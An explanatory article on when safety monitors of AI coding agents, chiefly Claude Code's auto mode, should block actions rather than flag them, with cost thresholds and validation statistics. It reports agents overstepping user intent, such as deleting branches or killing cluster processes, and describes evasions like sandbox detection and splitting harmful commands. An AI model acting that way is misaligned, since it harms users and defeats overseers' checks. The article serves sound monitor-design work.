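# When an automated safety monitor should be allowed to block, not just flag

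## What is the difference between a monitor that advises and one that decides?

A safety monitor is a classifier or an AI model that watches content, payments or actions and picks out those that are harmful. Banks use monitors on card payments, social media companies on posts, welfare agencies on claims, and AI laboratories on what people ask of their models and what the models then do. A new monitor usually only flags cases for a person to judge. Later, the people who run it may give it some degree of power to stop cases by itself.

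Suppose a programmer asks an AI coding agent, a program that writes code and runs commands for them, to free up some disk space. The agent finds a scratch folder full of old files and writes a command to delete everything in it older than a week. Two colleagues keep half-finished results in that folder. This example is invented, but agents do make such mistakes, and Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, a team's copies of its code on a server. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

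A monitor with the least authority only keeps a log. It scores the deletion command for danger and records the score, but the command still runs, and a second later the folder is empty. The log will help whoever tries to find out, days later, what happened to the results.

At the next level up, the monitor flags the deletion afterwards and a reviewer finds it in a queue. Anthropic runs this kind of pipeline over Claude Code sessions. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a re-grading of sessions that the pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Some contained unrequested harm that Anthropic grades as severe as deleting rows from a live database, which the pipeline had flagged correctly but too late to prevent.

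A monitor can advise by warning whoever is about to act, in time for them to reconsider, but the action goes ahead unless they change their mind. The warning can go to a person or to an AI agent. For example, Claude Code has a probe that scans for planted instructions in the files and web pages an agent reads. When the probe finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the text the agent works from, but the agent can still follow the planted instructions.

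Next comes the hold. The command waits until the programmer says yes or no. Anthropic lets users write "ask" rules for this, so that a command to publish code, for instance, always brings up a prompt, even where the company's classifier would have let it through. (A fixed pattern triggers the prompt there, not a classifier, but the degree of authority is the same.)

At the next level, the monitor may block an action, but a person can override it. Claude Code's auto mode works mostly this way, with a classifier checking commands that a person would otherwise have to approve one by one. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists something almost identical to the deletion in our example among the actions blocked by default, namely clearing files out of a shared scratch directory by wildcard or age instead of by name. The agent receives the refusal and looks for another way.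 The programmer can lift the block by explicitly asking for that specific deletion, but a general request isn't enough. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. The programmer can also open a list of recent denials and mark one for retry.

The strongest option is a block that no user request can lift. In auto mode, the built-in example is the block on data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users can still get around it by leaving auto mode or typing the command themselves. An organisation that wants a firmer block can add a deny rule to its centrally managed settings. The rule applies in every mode and before the classifier runs, so if it covered the shared folder, no instruction to the agent would get the folder deleted.

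An **advisory monitor** informs a person or a log but stops nothing by itself. A **decisive monitor** produces output that takes effect without a person's agreement. In this series, if nobody acts, the folder is deleted under the log, the flag and the warning, but kept under either kind of block. The hold can be advisory or decisive, depending on whether someone is there to answer it. If the programmer is at the desk, a person decides. If the agent is running unattended at three in the morning, the command never runs, so the hold has become a block. Claude Code has a mode for unattended work that makes this explicit by denying every command that would otherwise have waited for an answer.

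### The scale of automation

The idea that a machine's authority comes in steps is much older than coding agents. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of the steering a computer might take over. Their scale has ten steps. National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reprints a version that the American Bureau of Shipping uses for ships, which runs roughly as follows:

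1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries it out.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and whether the person hears of it is up to the computer.
10. It makes every decision and ignores the person.

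For a monitor, the "action" on this scale is the block. At step five, the monitor stops the deletion only if the programmer agrees. At step six, it stops the deletion in thirty seconds unless the programmer objects. So if the programmer doesn't respond, the monitor lets the deletion through at step five but blocks it at step six. The Bureau of Shipping draws a boundary at the same place, classing steps two to five as decision support and step six as the start of semi-autonomy. Auto mode is at step seven, since Claude Code blocks the command and then shows a notification.

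*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a single scale can't fully describe how automated a system is. A monitor that flags already gathers and analyses information without help, but it doesn't choose what to do. The gap between advising and deciding can be narrow, as shipping standards show. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, grades automated ships from A0 to A4. At A2 the system gathers the information, analyses it and starts the action, but a human must confirm the decision. At A3 the system does the same but only informs the human, so the authority to decide is the only function that moves from the human to the system.

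The same classifier, giving the same score, can either log a deletion or stop it. Giving a monitor the power to block is called **promotion**, and taking that power away is called **demotion**. Either may require only a change to a line of settings, with no change to the monitor itself.

### Scope, timing and failure

A full description of a monitor that can block includes which actions it can block, and whose. In auto mode, file reads and edits inside the project folder mostly skip the classifier, while shell commands and network requests go to it unless a narrower rule has already decided whether to allow them. Anthropic also widened the set of users in stages. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its individual and team plans, but kept it optional for large enterprises, whose administrators wanted time to review the change.

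Whether a monitor can decide or only advise also depends on when it runs. A monitor can prevent a deletion only if it runs beforehand, and that delays every action it checks. Claude Code uses the same classifier both before and after actions. When an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent, the classifier checks the task description before the subagent starts and each action before it runs, and it can block at either point. After the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the full history of what it did, but can only attach a warning to the results.

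When a monitor breaks down, it can fail open, which lets every action through, or fail closed, which stops every action. Failing closed is safer for the shared folder but worse for the programmer, who may be unable to work until somebody repairs the monitor. Anthropic chose differently for different checks. If the classifier returns no usable verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action. If a safety check refuses the request to review a subagent's finished work, the results go through with a warning that nobody has reviewed them and that the reader should treat them as untrusted. The subagent has already acted by then, so withholding its results would not undo much.

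In Claude Code, a user can tell the agent "don't push", and the classifier will then block pushes that it would normally allow. But Claude Code does not store that instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, and the software condenses long conversations to save space. If condensing removes the instruction, the block disappears without an error message. The documentation advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

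### Counting the errors

A monitor can go wrong in two ways, by stopping something harmless or by letting something harmful through. The table shows what this might look like for 10,000 actions by a coding agent.

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 40 | 9,860 | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags or blocks, here 40 out of 9,900, or about 0.4 percent. The **miss rate**, often called the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that it lets through, here 17 out of 100. Both rates match what Anthropic measured for auto mode when it introduced the feature. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff, and let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in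 which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful. Here it is 1 percent, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 83 out of 123, or about two thirds. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, a monitor with the same error rates would catch about 8 of them and still stop about 40 harmless ones, so its precision would fall to roughly 17 percent.

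Most monitors produce a score, and the **threshold** is the score above which they flag or block. Lowering it catches more harm but also stops more harmless work. Auto mode's classifier outputs only yes or no, but its two stages show the same trade-off. The first stage decides quickly and is instructed to lean towards blocking. On its own, it misses 6.6 percent of overreaching actions and stops 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. The second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first one flags. With both stages, the classifier stops only 0.4 percent of ordinary actions but misses 17 percent of overreaching ones.

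**Shadow mode** means running a monitor on live traffic and recording what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. **Drift** is a change in the traffic, the attackers or the monitored system that makes earlier accuracy figures outdated.

### What promotion changes

While the monitor only flags, a reviewer spends perhaps a minute on each of the 40 harmless actions in the table and sees nothing wrong, and the programmers never hear about it. Once the monitor can block, the same 40 errors stop 40 people from getting something harmless done, and no reviewer catches the errors first.

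How much harm a wrong block does depends on what the person can do next. In Claude Code's auto mode, it usually does very little, because the refusal goes back to the agent, which tries a different route. Anthropic says this makes the false positives bearable, because on a long task even a false positive rate of 0.4 percent would be a serious nuisance if each one ended the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the person. But when a fraud monitor wrongly stops a family's benefit payment, the family can't try another route a few seconds later.

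The 17 misses change too, which is easier to overlook. If a person was reading every command before it ran, each of those 17 had a second chance of being caught. When the monitor takes over the approving, whatever it lets through simply runs. (How much the second chance was worth is another matter, since people who approve prompts all day fall into the habit of approving them.)

A monitor that only advises can't prevent harm if nobody reads its flag in time. During a long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped the commands before they ran. If the monitor had only put a flag in a review queue, someone would have read about it the next morning. The shared folder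 is a smaller example of the same problem, because the deletion takes a second and no reviewer can respond that quickly. Where the harm is slow or easy to reverse, a flag may be enough. Claude Code lets agents edit files inside the project without asking the classifier because version control keeps the old copies and a person can look through the changes later.

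## How accurate must a monitor be before its blocks do more good than harm?

Nobody can be sure that a command is harmful before it runs, so a monitor has to block on a probability. Say the chance that the deletion in the shared folder is harmful is p. If the command is harmless and the monitor blocks it, the programmer loses a few minutes rewording the request. Call that cost C_fp, for a false positive. If the command is harmful and the monitor lets it through, two colleagues lose their results, at a cost of C_fn, for a false negative. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

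p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose the wrong block delays the programmer by five minutes and the lost results set the colleagues back 495 minutes, a little over eight hours. A miss then does 99 times as much harm as a wrong block, so the monitor should block whenever p is above 5/500, or 1 percent. If the two errors do equal harm, it should block only when p is above 50 percent.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any decision with two options and two possible truths, and shows that it depends only on the ratio of the costs. Stopping something that is probably fine can therefore be the right choice. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, because it may prevent more fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment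 loses the whole sum, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent. One monitor can need many thresholds because these costs vary with the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4 percent, but a $50 payment only once it passes about 23 percent.

### A million actions

The table compares two monitors on a hypothetical million actions by coding agents, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Both monitors miss 10 percent of the harmful actions. The first has the false positive rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, 0.4 percent, and the second has a rate of 0.05 percent, one-eighth of that.

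| | 0.4% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful actions let through | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless actions blocked | about 4,000 | about 500 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 15% |
| Blocking pays if a miss costs more than | 44 wrong blocks | 5.6 wrong blocks |

Under the assumptions above, the first monitor's wrong blocks waste about 333 hours and its correct blocks save about 743, so blocking is worthwhile even though 98 in 100 blocks stop something harmless. If a miss did no more harm than a wrong block, neither monitor should block, because even the better one would make 500 wrong blocks to prevent 90 misses.

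The same sum gives the highest false positive rate that a blocking monitor can afford. With a base rate π and a miss rate m, it is

(1 − m) × π / (1 − π) × C_fn / C_fp

For the million actions, blocking does more good than harm only if the monitor wrongly blocks less than about 0.9 percent of harmless actions when a miss is 99 times as harmful as a wrong block. The limit falls to 0.09 percent when a miss is ten times as harmful, and to 0.009 percent when the two are equally harmful.

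Precision is an average, though, and an average can hide a group of blocks that does more harm than good. Suppose only 5 of the first monitor's 2,000 lowest-scoring blocks stop harmful actions. Those 5 save 41 hours, while the other 1,995 waste 166. The operator should raise the threshold to let those 2,000 actions through, even though the monitor's blocks save more time than they waste overall.

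### The base-rate problem

Precision falls with the base rate, and when only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, even a tiny error rate on harmless actions produces more alarms than real harm does. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is.

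Axelsson imagines a small office network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two attempted break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are real. The detection rate matters much less. With the false alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, catching only 70 percent of break-ins lowers the share of real alarms from 66 to 58 percent.

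Axelsson was worried about the security officer who has to read the alarms. Research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. A precision of 2 percent would therefore ruin an advisory monitor, since people would stop reading its flags. A decisive monitor doesn't need anyone to read them, so whether its false alarms are tolerable depends on what a wrong block costs. (Even cheap blocks have a limit, because users who meet 44 wrong blocks for every right one will look for the off switch.)

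The problem usually doesn't show up in tests, because they contain a far higher proportion of harmful actions than live traffic does. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, the first monitor in the table would have a precision of 99.6 percent. Accuracy is also misleading. A monitor that never blocks anything is correct on 99.99 percent of the million live actions, compared with 99.6 percent for the first monitor.

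*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for catching AI agents that go rogue, reports a monitor that catches 95.4 percent of rogue runs and flags 5.6 percent of the others. In its test set 8.1 percent of runs are rogue, which gives a precision of 60 percent. At 1 in 10,000, the same error rates would give about 0.17 percent, or one real alert in nearly 600. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another benchmark for agent monitors, deals with this by computing precision at a chosen base rate:

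precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

where f is the false positive rate.

Even a detector with a good overall score can raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One of them has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random attack above a random harmless run about 88 percent of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80 percent of attacks and 2 in 100 runs were attacks, its precision (the share of flagged runs that were attacks) was 7.6 percent. At 1 attack in 1,000 runs, its calculated precision is 0.4 percent. Several detectors also raised more false alarms on the harder harmless runs. The kind of harmless run mattered as much as the base rate, so correcting for the base rate alone isn't enough.

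A monitor's own probabilities need the same correction. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions gives an action a score of 90 percent. If 1 in 10,000 actions in live use is harmful, Elkan's formula lowers the probability of harm to about 0.09 percent. To reach the 1 percent threshold in the folder example, the raw score would have to pass 99 percent. The formula assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look the same in live use as in training, but attackers have a strong incentive to make their harmful actions look different.

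### Sending doubtful cases to a person

The monitor can also hold an action for a reviewer. Suppose a review takes time r and the reviewer always decides correctly and in time. Review is then better than allowing the action when p is above r / C_fn, and better than blocking it when p is below 1 − r / C_fp. If a review takes half a minute, it is the best option for the shared folder when p is between 0.1 percent and 90 percent, a range that includes both monitors in the table. Reviewing all 4,090 of the first monitor's flags would take 34 hours, while its wrong blocks would waste 333 hours.

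*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's 1970 rule for referring doubtful cases, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier decides alone when the probability that a case is positive is below 20 percent or above 80 percent, and refers everything in between.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the lower limit to AI models that decide when to ask for help. A model should hand over when its chance of being right falls below 1 − r / C, where r is how bad it is to ask and C is how bad an error is. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the limit is 75 percent. The eight models tested behaved as if the limit were anywhere from 53 percent to more than 100 percent, with no pattern by size, so an operator who leaves the limit to the model is choosing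 one more or less at random. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in two thirds of the conditions.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and this changes the limits a great deal. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the formulas for medicine, where a doctor can treat a patient, leave them alone, or order an imperfect test first. For a reviewer who stops a share s of harmful actions and passes a share t of harmless ones, the limits become

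lower: ((1 − t)C_fp + r) / ((1 − t)C_fp + sC_fn)

upper: (tC_fp − r) / (tC_fp + (1 − s)C_fn)

Suppose the reviewer stops 80 percent of harmful actions and passes 95 percent of harmless ones. The range in which review is best shrinks to between 0.2 and 4 percent. The first monitor's flags, at 2.2 percent, should still go to the reviewer. The second monitor's flags, at 15 percent, should be blocked without review. The reviewer would approve 18 of the 90 harmful actions, losing about 150 hours, while blocking every flag would waste only 42. With a perfect reviewer, the second monitor would have stayed advisory, so the decision to let it block depends as much on the reviewer's errors as on its own.

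Slow reviewers add waiting time to r. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) counts the expected wait for a human against asking. If an idle minute counts as much as a working one, a half-minute review after a four-and-a-half-minute wait counts as much as a wrong block. If the wait is any longer, blocking is better than review at any probability of harm.

Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 reviews and gets steadily worse after that. In the simulation, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the monitor sent every action for review, compared with 42 percent when it sent 64 percent of all actions. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the numbers themselves mean little. But r and the reviewer's error rates clearly depend on how many cases the monitor sends, and the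 simple limits treat them as fixed.

An error that the monitor allows can also make later errors worse, for instance when an agent builds on a file it has already corrupted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which the expected harm of an average action is a third of the cost of reviewing it. In that example, the cheapest policy is to review nothing if errors stay separate, but to review about a fifth of actions if they spread.

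### When the cheapest policy is to reject everything

Depending on how harmful each kind of mistake is, a monitor can be so weak that its output should never change the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four AI reviewers and a separate monitor judge 720 proposed code changes (patches), half of which failed their tests. When accepting a bad patch was treated as equally bad as rejecting a good one, a pipeline that combined the scores accepted 58 to 68 percent of patches. When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times worse, the highest acceptable risk of a patch being bad fell to 1/11, about 9 percent, and the pipeline accepted none.

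This follows from the monitor's error rates. In its simplest form, the monitor gave each patch a warning or an all-clear, and it warned about 54.5 percent of the bad test patches and 35 percent of the good ones. With half the patches bad, one that got the all-clear still had a 41 percent chance of failing. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the warning is useful only when between about 6 and 12.5 percent of patches are bad. Below that range the operator should accept every patch, and above it the operator should reject every patch. Real projects may well have a smaller share of bad patches than this test, so the result doesn't justify rejecting all AI-written code.

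Kudum and colleagues also tried telling the reviewers about the costs and letting them decide. The reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every patch, and their risk estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, even though the patches and evidence were the same. It is safer to ask the model only for a probability and apply the threshold in ordinary code.

Turan's guard for coding agents produced a similar result. Letting through an action that should have been blocked carried 50 times the penalty of a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest overall penalty sent almost everything to a person. But 83 of the 125 test actions, which Turan had chosen to be hard, needed approval or a block. In traffic where nearly everything is harmless, sending it all to a person would require an enormous amount of unnecessary review.

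### What a wrong block costs

A wrong block does little harm when the agent can quickly try another way, as in auto mode. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, checks what the command did, and then either keeps the result or rolls it back and tells the agent why. A wrong block may delay the work by only seconds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a second agent reviews risky actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents this review as an alternative to constant requests for approval. OpenAI reports that Codex often recovers from a rejection by finding a safer way to continue. The user can also approve a denied action for one retry.

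Other blocks are harder to undo. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers who build on its models, warns that there is no general way to resume a conversation that this monitoring has stopped. A false alarm late in a long job can therefore disrupt far more than the action that triggered it. The harm is greater still when someone loses an account they work from or a benefit that pays the rent. An appeal reduces that harm only if it succeeds soon enough, for example before the rent is due.

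False positives do more harm when they keep falling on the same people than when the same number are spread across many users, and an average rate doesn't show how they are distributed. Suppose the first monitor's 0.4 percent false positive rate is 0.2 percent for most users but 4.2 percent for a group that takes 5 percent of the actions. The group's rate might be higher because its members write in another language. If they are no more likely to do harm than other users, precision among them is about 0.2 percent, well below the 1 percent threshold. Blocking still does more good than harm overall, but it hurts this group on balance, even without counting the added harm of being blocked repeatedly.

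### Can anyone measure these costs?

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows how much harm each kind of mistake does. Five minutes of a programmer's time and a day of a colleague's are easy to compare, but a family's missed benefit payment and a loss of public money have no common unit. The operator's records may not help either. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that a system that lets everything run has no stops in its logs, so the organisation has to state how much harm a stop does.

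The usual reply is that anyone who sets a threshold has already chosen how to weigh misses against false alarms. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy once the risk of serious prostate cancer passes 10 percent. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. At a threshold of 5 percent the ratio is 19, and at 30 percent it is about 2.3. Likewise, an operator who blocks with the first monitor is acting as if a miss were at least 44 times as bad as a wrong block.

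The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the implied ratio is a good one. Doctors who treat tuberculosis say they would start treatment when the probability of disease is 20 to 50 percent, according to de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Calculations from the harms of the disease and the drugs put the threshold at 2 to 3 percent. The doctors' threshold implies that an untreated case is at most four times as bad as a needless treatment, while the calculated threshold implies that it is more than thirty times as bad. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In a study from Rwanda, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent. Someone who weighs a monitor's harms in the same way will want stronger evidence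 before a block than a calculation from the harms alone requires, and that isn't obviously a mistake.

The sum also ignores who is harmed by each kind of error. A bank loses money on the frauds it misses, while its customers bear most of the trouble of a wrongly refused payment, so a bank that counts only its own losses will block too much. The cost rule can't settle how much weight each side should get, but it can show when the disagreement affects the decision. People who think a miss is 60 times as bad as a wrong block and people who think it is 200 times as bad can both accept the first monitor's blocks, since both figures are above the required 44. Someone who puts the ratio at 10 can't, but could accept the second monitor's blocks, which require only 5.6. Cutting false positives lowers the required ratio, so people can agree to allow blocking without first agreeing on how much worse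 a miss is.

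## What evidence shows that a monitor is accurate enough?

The arithmetic so far assumes that a monitor's error rates are known. Measuring them requires a validation file, a collection of test cases for which people already know the right answer. The file needs both harmless and harmful actions. Ten thousand harmless actions can show how often a monitor blocks wrongly, but not how much harm it misses.

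### What the file should hold

The false positive rate should be measured on a random sample of harmless actions from the live traffic the monitor will check, because harmless cases that developers make up tend to be easier than real ones. Anthropic's 0.4 percent figure comes from its own staff, who may not work like a customer's accountants. A few weeks in shadow mode would give the customer its own figure. Live traffic also contains occasional harmful actions, so a person should read every block before counting it as an error. This review is quick when a monitor blocks only a few dozen actions in 10,000.

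Measuring a monitor's miss rate requires real harmful actions, which are scarce. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about three million random actions to find 300 harmful ones, which would take 25,000 hours at half a minute per action. Operators therefore collect cases that somebody happened to notice. Anthropic explains that the 52 cases behind the coding-agent monitor's 17 percent miss rate came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Harmful actions that nobody noticed aren't in the set. If the monitor overlooks the same things as people do, its true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

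Synthetic cases cover harms that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send data to outsiders, and its monitor missed 5.7 percent of them. These results should stay separate from those for the 52 real cases, because combining them would give a miss rate of about 6 percent, which describes neither kind of harm.

Synthetic cases can also include hints about the right answer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents do more than a user asked. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what the user had consented to. Without that statement, and with the rest of the prompt unchanged, it overstepped in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios. The study tested agents, but a monitor that reads such a prompt gets the same hint, and real users rarely write down what is off limits.

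The file also needs attacks by testers who are trying to evade the new monitor, since past cases can't adapt to it. Wu and colleagues, whose system tries out each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, list some ways around it. An attacker could write code that detects the copy and waits, or could split a harmful change across several commands that each look innocent. Neither of the test sets they used includes an attacker who uses these methods.

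Results should be available by language and by user group, but a random sample may contain too few cases from some of them. For example, the group in the last section took 5 percent of the actions and had a false positive rate of 4.2 percent. A random sample of 300 actions would contain about 15 from that group, and about half the time the monitor would allow all 15. The operator should draw extra cases from small groups.

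Finally, some of the cases should be ones the developers never saw, because a monitor adjusted until it does well on one set of cases may do worse on new ones. Anthropic used its collection of overreaching actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to choose which text the classifier reads, so the 17 percent may make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

Testing a monitor on cases held back at random from the collection used to build it can overstate its accuracy on new kinds of work. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) built a deliberately crude monitor, a table recording whether each tool was mostly used in harmful or harmless steps. They measured it by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and the share of harm caught are both high. The table scored 0.90 on held-back cases from areas of work included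 in its data, but 0.50 on an area that was not. A test set should therefore come from different projects, customers or tools than the data used to build the monitor.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a monitor's true miss rate is p and the file contains n independent harmful cases. The chance that the monitor catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent and n is 300, that chance is just under 5 percent. So if a monitor does catch all 300, its developer can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses less than 1 percent. In general, when there are no errors in n cases, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about

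3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The same rule works for false positives. To show a rate below 0.05 percent, which the better monitor in the last section had, takes about 6,000 harmless cases, all passed.

A single error makes the test considerably longer:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
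| 0 | 300 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 630 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 775 | 15,500 |

The operator has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases after each error until the result looks good would make the bound meaningless.

These are minimum sizes, and a good monitor can easily fail a test this small. A monitor that misses 0.5 percent of harmful cases, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 300. A fair test of such a monitor needs many more cases.

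Many real tests are smaller than this and do contain errors. The Wilson interval then gives the range of true rates that fit the result. For a share q of errors in n cases, it is

(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A miss rate of 17 percent in 52 cases means about 9 misses, and the interval runs from 9 to 30 percent. The false positive rate is much better known. About 40 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions give an interval from 0.29 to 0.54 percent.

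The wide interval matters more for some decisions than for others. In the shared-folder example, where a miss does 99 times as much harm as a wrong block, raising the miss rate from 9 to 30 percent lowers the highest acceptable false positive rate from 0.9 to 0.7 percent. The monitor's rate of 0.4 percent is below both limits. But a programmer who plans to stop reading commands will care a great deal whether 9 or 30 harmful actions in 100 get through.

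Small groups have the same problem. If the monitor makes no errors on 300 harmless cases in Welsh, its false positive rate in Welsh could still be 1 percent, 20 times the target in the table's last column. Anyone who checks 20 groups at 95 percent confidence should also expect about one of the bounds to be wrong.

An AI monitor may also give different verdicts on the same case on different runs, and the bound applies to how often this happens too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI models on proposed code changes. Twenty repeats could show only that one model's verdicts flipped less than about 16 percent of the time. The test had 35 correct changes, so even a reviewer that passed all of them could have a false positive rate above 8 percent.

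### When the bounds fail

The 3/n rule assumes that every case is drawn independently from the traffic the monitor will handle. Near-copies violate that assumption. Qu and colleagues made their 500 scenarios by varying 101 originals, and their duplicate filter removed only 5 candidates. If a monitor handled all 500 correctly, the rule would put its error rate below 0.6 percent. But if the monitor always gets the variants of an original all right or all wrong, there are effectively only 101 cases, and the bound is 3 percent. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, so it is safer to count originals.

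Repetition can also distort the score. In one set of agent runs that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, harmful runs averaged about seven steps and harmless ones fewer than two. A guard model's F1 was 0.90 with all steps weighted equally, but 0.72 with all runs weighted equally. Labeling every step harmful would have scored 0.84.

Wrong labels can make a monitor look worse or better than it is. Qu and colleagues had two people check 50 runs that a set of rules had already labelled. They agreed with each other on 44. The rules had marked 25 runs as overstepping, but 6 of those were acceptable according to the human labels. If a developer used the 25 as harmful test cases, a perfect monitor would let those 6 through and appear to miss 24 percent of the harmful cases. A monitor that had learned the rules' mistakes would get a perfect score. A developer can't demonstrate a miss rate below 1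 percent with labels that are wrong more often than that, so people have to recheck every apparent error and a sample of the apparent successes.

The rule also fails when an adversary picks the cases. Suppose a red team (a group hired to attack a system) tries 1,000 attacks and 5 get through. The success rate is 0.5 percent, but a real attacker who finds those 5 will use them every time. Another red team with more patience or a better starting idea might have beaten the same monitor half the time. A red team's success rate describes only the attacks it tried. It doesn't measure how often the monitor misses harm in live traffic, where most harm may come from careless agents rather than attackers.

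If a red team fails 200 times, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent on its success rate, but that bound covers only further attempts generated in the same way by the same people. It is more useful to know whether the team found a way through, how long it took, what access the team had, and whether the method works on other actions. If the team finds one reliable way to get any deletion past the monitor, that is a reason not to promote the monitor from flagging to blocking, however many attempts failed first.

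### Does the monitor follow permission?

A monitor can score well on a large and varied set of cases by reacting to features that usually go with harm, such as the word "delete" in a command. But a monitor for agents has to judge whether the user authorised an action, because the same deletion is fine if the user asked for it and harmful if they didn't. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tested monitors for AI agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses, found that a fixed policy stopped nothing, because the limits depended on each client's request. The cheapest AI judge that still caught most violations reached an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for agreement between experts.

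Several studies from 2026 test this by changing only one fact in a scenario. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 50 scenarios with four versions each. The action is the same in all four, but the evidence shows that it is permitted in two and forbidden in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn permission to issue refunds. A monitor that always blocks or always allows therefore gets half the versions wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200 versions and all agreed on 186.

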